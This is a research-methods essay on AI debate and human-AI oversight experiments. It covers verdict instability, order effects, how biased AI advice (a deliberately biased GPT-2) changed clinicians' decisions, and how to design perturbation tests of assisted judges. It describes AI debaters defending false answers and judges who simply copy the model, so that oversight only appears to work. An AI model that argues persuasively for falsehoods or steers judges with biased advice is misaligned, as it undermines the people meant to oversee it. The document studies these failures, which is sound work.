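A judge who has heard both sides can still give a different verdict if the debate is repeated. The arguments might appear in another order, a stronger debater might defend the other answer, or the same debaters might choose different evidence.

The |a − b| bound also applies to the order of the arguments, where a is accuracy when the argument for the true answer comes first and b is accuracy when it comes second. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model without an assigned belief, a was 83.3% and b was 42.4%, so swapping the order must have changed at least 40.9% of its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers tested with assigned beliefs, showed no significant effect of order.

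Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders, but they report results by order only for AI judges. Using both orders stops a preference for the first argument from favouring the truth on average, but that preference could still decide individual verdicts, and the human results can't show how many verdicts depended on order. Which argument judges favour may also depend on the debate's format. The small models favoured the first argument when both sides wrote at the same time, whereas in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, judges favoured the second speaker when the two sides took turns. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment also took turns after their opening statements.

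Skill is another source of instability. Khan and colleagues rated AI debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. They gave each debater separate ratings for defending true and false answers, and most debaters did better with the truth. If E₁ is the rating of the debater with the true answer and E₂ is the rating of its opponent with the false one, the judge is right with probability

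1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Suppose the truth is worth 200 points. Two equally skilled debaters then give the judge an accuracy of 76%. If one debater is 150 points stronger than the other, her accuracy is 88% when the stronger one has the true answer and 57% when the weaker one has it. Swapping the debaters' sides would change at least 31% of her verdicts, about the same as reversing a human consultant in Michael and colleagues' experiment. (The 200 and 150 points are invented.)

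Researchers usually avoid this problem by making two copies of one model debate each other. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges' verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Higher accuracy limits how often verdicts can flip, so better debaters might also make verdicts steadier. The evidence from human judges is similar but weaker. They were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and 84% of debates between people, a difference that could be chance.

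Even equally skilled debaters can argue better in one debate than in another. Khan and colleagues found that the most common reason for a wrong human verdict in debate was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistakes, or about 7% of all debates. In another attempt, the honest side might have used that evidence and changed the verdict. Some correct verdicts might also have changed if the dishonest side had found its best argument, but nobody can count those from the transcripts of a single debate.

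For their main results, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one it rated most persuasive. This should make argument quality vary less between runs. However, as with the pooled fact-checks in the DeepMind experiment, the judge sees only one selected text and cannot tell how different the others were.

Letting the judge decide when to stop makes her verdict somewhat less stable. Michael and colleagues deducted a small amount from her score for every extra round. In 25% of the mistakes in debates, she had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other, and in another 8% she had stopped immediately after changing her mind. If her opinion moves back and forth, the verdict depends on when she ends the debate. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after any change of mind, which would give the other side a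 chance to reply.

AI judges seem to benefit less from rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a single critique gave AI judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate on coding and logic problems. People and AI models may differ in this respect, but the tasks may also explain the result. Those judges could inspect the whole problem, while a person who can't read the story sees only the passages someone quotes.

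### Votes and discussions after a debate

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, so the members never met. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. With either method, 14 more groups were right after the debate than before it, and in the end only two more groups were right under weighted voting than under majority voting.

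Part of this larger gain is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Individual accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% across the 324 people who read debates, so the accuracy of a three-person majority should rise from about 48% to about 63%. The panel gains 15 points when individuals gain ten because, near 50%, the majority's accuracy changes about one and a half times as much as individual accuracy.

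The same magnification can also make verdicts less stable. If a new set of arguments on the same question lowered each member's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, the majority's chance would fall from about 57% to 43%. Voting averages out the members' separate guesses, but it can't average out one debater's poor choice of quotation, because every member has read the same debate. To reduce that risk, each member would have to read a different debate on the question.

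Some participants discussed the debate in groups of two to four before giving a final answer. They talked for three to ten minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Of the 127 people in these groups, seven changed from a right answer to a wrong one during the discussion, and six changed from wrong to right. Accuracy stayed at about 62%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

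In another condition, each person joined a discussion with two AI judges, one with a true general belief and one with a false one. People who began with a true belief went from 66.7% to 70.2% correct during the discussion, a change that could easily be due to chance. The AI judges with a true belief were 98.8% correct after reading the debate but fell to 88.4% in the discussion, because they gave up some correct verdicts when others disagreed.

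## How to test the question directly

A direct test would show people original and perturbed versions of the same items, with and without an assistant, and count how often their verdicts change. No published sandwiching experiment appears to have done this. Three experiments on medical and hiring decisions come closest. They varied the race, religion or sex of the person in the case rather than rewording the question. Such a change counts as a perturbation as long as the correct decision stays the same.

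### Experiments that came close

The most relevant study is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between medical help and the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent.

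The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or Black, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-2, a small language model. The researchers had trained one version of the model to be much more likely to suggest the police for Black or Muslim men, while another version was equally likely to suggest them for all groups. The advice either recommended calling for a particular kind of help or flagged a risk of violence.

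The table shows the odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means that the detail made no difference.

| | No AI | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black versus white | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim versus religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black versus white | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
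| Non-experts, Muslim versus religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

If people called the police for 40% of the white men, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean calling them for about 51% of the Black men. Only the ratios for biased recommendations differed significantly from 1. This is good evidence of transmission, since the man's race or religion changed the advice and the advice changed the verdict. A rough comparison with the people who worked alone, based on the published confidence intervals, supports this in three of the four rows. In the fourth, race among non-experts, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

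Biased flags did no measurable harm, but participants showed no sign of following them. The advice always came from the version of the summary the participant was reading, so we can't easily tell whether people would have accepted the same advice as readily about a white man. Nobody judged the same summary twice, so the experiment gives no flip rate or noise floor.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, kept some of the advice fixed and varied only the patient shown to the judges. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played from the same script by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four questions and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. Both groups saw the same saved advice for the first two questions and chatted with the model for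 the other two.

Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the group that saw the white man and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw the Black woman. The gap between the groups barely changed, from 16 points to 15, so the advice raised accuracy without making it depend less on which patient the physicians saw. But with one case and 25 physicians in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap.

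*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 528 people chose which applicants to interview from résumés of similar quality. Names and memberships indicated the applicants' race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control which group was favoured. People chose white and non-white applicants equally often without AI or with neutral recommendations, but when the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that people follow skewed advice, but the participants compared several applicants at once and never judged two versions of the same application.

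### Varying the page and the advice separately

A full test needs six conditions. Two have no assistant. In the other four, researchers choose separately which version the judge reads and which version they give the assistant.

| Page the judge reads | No assistant | Assistant saw the original | Assistant saw the rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C |
| Rewording | D | E | F |

Comparing A with D shows how much the wording affects people working alone. B and E have the same assistant output but different pages, so any difference is the direct effect of wording on a judge who has help. Comparing B with C shows the effect of the assistant's output, since the page is the same in both. Comparing B with F gives the combined effect, which is the one that matters in ordinary use because the judge and the assistant usually work from the same version.

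Adam and colleagues had the equivalents of cells A, B, D and F, but not the mismatched cells C and E. Those cells would also show whether the two effects depend on each other. For example, a warning about drug doses might change the verdict only when the page draws attention to the dose.

If the perturbation swaps the order of two options and the assistant recommends "option A", that label will refer to the other option in a mismatched cell. The assistant should therefore name the option by its content. It should also avoid quoting a phrase that appears in only one version, because the judge may notice that it isn't on her page.

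The effects of a chat are harder to separate because the judge's questions may depend on the wording she read. Even if the assistant has the same version in both cases, a difference between B and E could come from her questions and the replies to them. Researchers could separate these effects by showing one person's saved conversation to other judges, giving some the original page and others the reworded one.

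### Why one saved answer is not enough

Saving the assistant's outputs lets researchers show the same text with both pages. It also leaves a record if the model later changes. Goh and colleagues queried GPT-4 repeatedly during their study and found that its suggestions stayed much the same. When they tried the case again on the May 2024 version, it sometimes recommended an urgent stress test instead of the emergency department.

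With only one saved output for each version, any difference between the two outputs could be due to chance. In the gain and loss experiment by Zhang and colleagues, advice changed between repeated runs of the same frame about a fifth as often as it changed between frames, even with the models' randomness set to zero. They therefore generated each answer three times and compared all nine pairs across the two frames.

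An experiment with human judges could draw ten outputs for each version and assign them at random. Researchers could then measure disagreement on the same page in three situations:

- The judges see the same output, so any disagreement comes from the judges.
- They see different outputs generated from the same version, which adds the assistant's own noise.
- They see outputs generated from different versions, which adds the effect of the rewording on the assistant.

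Only the increase from the second situation to the third is transmission. If a study saved only one output for each version, its estimate of transmission would also include the assistant's noise.

### One judge twice, or two judges once

The simplest way to find out whether a person's verdict flips is to show her both the original page and the reworded one. But if she remembers her verdict on the original, she may repeat it without thinking about the reworded page.

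Memory can also distort the correction for noise. A judge is more likely to recognize an identical page than a reworded one, so her noise floor will look too low and the effect of rewording too large. Separating the two readings by several weeks and many other items would help. The assistant may also have taught her something the first time, so the unaided verdicts should come first or come from other people.

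Using different judges for the two versions avoids the memory problem but adds disagreement between judges. Suppose two people who read different versions disagree on 30% of items, while two people who read the same version disagree on 22%. The 8-point difference is due to the perturbation. The 22% should be an average over both versions, because people may disagree more about one than the other.

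These 8 points imply that at least about 28% of judges, not just 8%, would give a different verdict if they read the other version. If a share p of judges mark an answer as sound in one version and a share q in the other, the rewording adds (p − q)² to the rate of disagreement, so an increase of 8 points corresponds to a difference of about 28 percentage points between p and q. For example, 99% of judges might mark the original as sound but only 71% the rewording, which gives roughly the 22% and 30% above.

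If the rewording moved equal numbers of judges in each direction, p and q would be the same and the corrected figure would be zero, however many verdicts flipped. The between-judge method can therefore miss flips that would be obvious if each person judged both versions.

A practical compromise is to give each judge every item in one randomly chosen cell, then bring some judges back later for repeats and rewordings. The first round provides most of the data without any memory problem, and the second provides each returning judge's flip rate and noise floor.

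### When noise hides the effect

Bellibatlu and colleagues apply the same correction to AI judges in *JudgeSense*. Each AI judge assesses an item twice under one wording of the instructions and twice under another. The researchers subtract the judge's self-agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings, so that ordinary noise doesn't count as sensitivity to wording.

This correction understates the effect for a very noisy judge. Suppose a judge gives her preferred verdict 80% of the time, so she contradicts herself on 32% of repeats. Even if the rewording completely reverses her preference, her two verdicts will differ only 68% of the time. Subtracting the 32% leaves a corrected effect of 36 points, whereas a judge with no noise would show an effect of 100 points.

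Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this happen with one AI judge. It seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent program than when they queried it directly, because its agreement with itself had fallen more than its agreement across wordings. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

Many people would fail that test. In the small retest with pairs of AI answers, people repeated only 68% of their choices. Excluding everyone below 90% would leave a sample of unusually consistent judges, so a human study should instead report the flip rate and the noise floor separately for each condition. This matters especially if assistance changes the noise floor, as the adoption model predicts for a judge who follows the assistant only some of the time. Her corrected effect could shrink just because her verdicts had become noisier.

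### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge who marks everything as sound will never change a verdict, so the test needs relevant edits as well as harmless ones, as in the tool by Dev and colleagues. In the ibuprofen example, a relevant edit would add that the woman is thirty weeks pregnant.

Suppose unaided judges change 20% of their verdicts after harmless edits and 70% after relevant ones, and that with an assistant's help they change 8% and 40%. The assistant has made them much steadier under harmless edits, but also far less likely to change their verdicts after relevant ones. We would miss this second effect if we tested only harmless edits.

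Researchers could also use the mismatched cells here, by showing the judge the question about the pregnant woman with advice the assistant wrote for the original question. If the judge marks the answer as unsound, she has caught a problem the assistant had no chance to see.

Copying the assistant can also make an oversight method look better than it is. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe a judge who believes whatever answer an AI model argues for. If the model is usually truthful, this judge will be very accurate while providing no oversight. They propose comparing the probability a judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it with the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

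Their experiment used an AI judge and did not perturb the questions, but a test of stability could use the same check. On some items, judges would see advice for the wrong answer with both versions of the page. A judge who gives the same wrong verdict both times is consistent only because she copies the assistant.

### How many verdicts the test needs

Suppose assistance lowers the flip rate from 20% to 12%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of pairs needed in each condition:

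(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.20 − 0.12)² ≈ 326

Each pair has one verdict on the original and one on the rewording, so this means 652 verdicts with help and 652 without. It also assumes that the pairs are independent, which would require a new judge and a new item for each pair.

In practice, each judge will supply several pairs, and some judges flip more often than others. With ten pairs per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between one judge's flips, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.05, which brings it to about 473 pairs, or 48 judges, in each condition. With a correlation of 0.2, it rises to about 913 pairs, or 92 judges. Using the same items for many judges can increase the required number further. Such dependence can change a study's conclusions. When Bellibatlu and colleagues stopped treating AI models from the same company as independent, two of their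 four claims no longer held.

Testing whether assistance reduces the effect of wording itself, and not just the overall flip rate, requires a much larger sample. Suppose the noise floor is 12% without help and 8% with it, and rewording adds 8 points without help and 4 points with it. Detecting that 4-point difference would take about 2,200 independent pairs of each of four kinds (repeated and reworded, with and without help). A small study could show that assisted verdicts are steadier, but probably not whether the cause was less noise or less sensitivity to wording.

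### Analysing the results

Adam and colleagues used mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a verdict while allowing for differences between judges and between cases. This method suits a perturbation that should push verdicts in one direction, such as a change of race. An ordinary rewording may push some items towards "sound" and others towards "unsound", so its average effect could be close to zero even if many verdicts flip.

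A better model would predict whether two verdicts on an item differ. Its predictors would be whether the verdicts came from different wordings, whether the judge had help, and the interaction between the two, again allowing for differences between judges and items. Researchers should then convert the results into percentage points, since an interaction on the odds scale can look quite different from a change in flip rates. Because several pairs may share one verdict, researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole judges and whole items. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled whole scenarios along with all the responses to them.

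### Materials with known errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a good source of items. It contains long solutions to hard questions, and experts have either confirmed each solution as correct or marked its errors. The table lists some of its datasets. The scores measure how well the best of the tested models and the human experts told correct work from flawed work, with 1 as a perfect score.

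| Dataset | Reliable solutions | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 | 0.94 | 0.55 (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 382 | 0.80 | Not measured |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 190 | 0.87 | Not measured |
| CELS Lojban, scored by sentence | 120 | 0.90 | 0.92 (one expert) |
| CELS Surgery, scored by sentence | 212 | 0.94 | 0.94 (majority of three clinicians) |

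The science and mathematics sets include correct and flawed solutions to the same questions, so they already provide edits that should change the verdict. Researchers would have to write the harmless rewordings themselves and have experts check them. *JudgeSense* reduces this work by rewording only the judge's instructions, so twenty templates cover all 880 items. That approach wouldn't test how rewording the solution affects the verdict.

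Researchers can also use the marked errors to study the reasons for a verdict. A judge might reject a flawed solution in both wordings but blame a different step each time. Her verdict would be stable, but if the solution had only one error, at least one of her reasons would be wrong. This is a realistic concern because some models that were good at recognizing flawed solutions were noticeably worse at identifying the flaw.

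Many of the flaws in these materials are artificial, and experts did not always agree about them. The best models from 2025 already matched or beat the experts on several datasets, so a sandwiching experiment would need a weaker assistant or a more reliable standard than one expert's opinion. The datasets in the table are also so small that many judges would have to share items.

Researchers should include both easy and borderline items. *Jagged Judges* found that, among predictors that take little compute, initial agreement within a group of AI models best predicted which items' verdicts would later change. Measuring this agreement could help researchers choose items in advance, although nobody has shown that it predicts which items make people change their minds.

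### What different results would mean

| Effect of assistance | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Verdicts become steadier | Flips after harmless edits become rarer, and judges still respond to edits that change the answer |
| Judges become insensitive | Verdicts change less often after both harmless and relevant edits |
| The assistant's sensitivity unsettles verdicts | Flips become more common, mainly when the assistant's version changes and the page stays the same |
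| On-and-off reliance unsettles verdicts | Flips after rewording and changes on identical repeats rise by similar amounts |
| Agreement rises but stability falls | Judges of the same version disagree less often, but their majority verdict flips more often between versions |

Detecting the last pattern requires showing everyone on a panel the same assistant output. If each member gets a different random output, the changes it causes in their verdicts may cancel out in the vote, and the experiment will miss the shared flips that would occur if everyone used one saved answer.

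An unchanged flip rate can also be misleading. Suppose a rewording adds 10 points of disagreement when people work alone. When they have help, rewording only the page adds 3 points, and rewording only the assistant's version adds 7 points on other items. The total is still 10, so without the mismatched cells, the assistant would appear to have made no difference. In fact, it would have reduced the direct effect of the wording on judges from 10 points to 3, while adding 7 points through its own instability.
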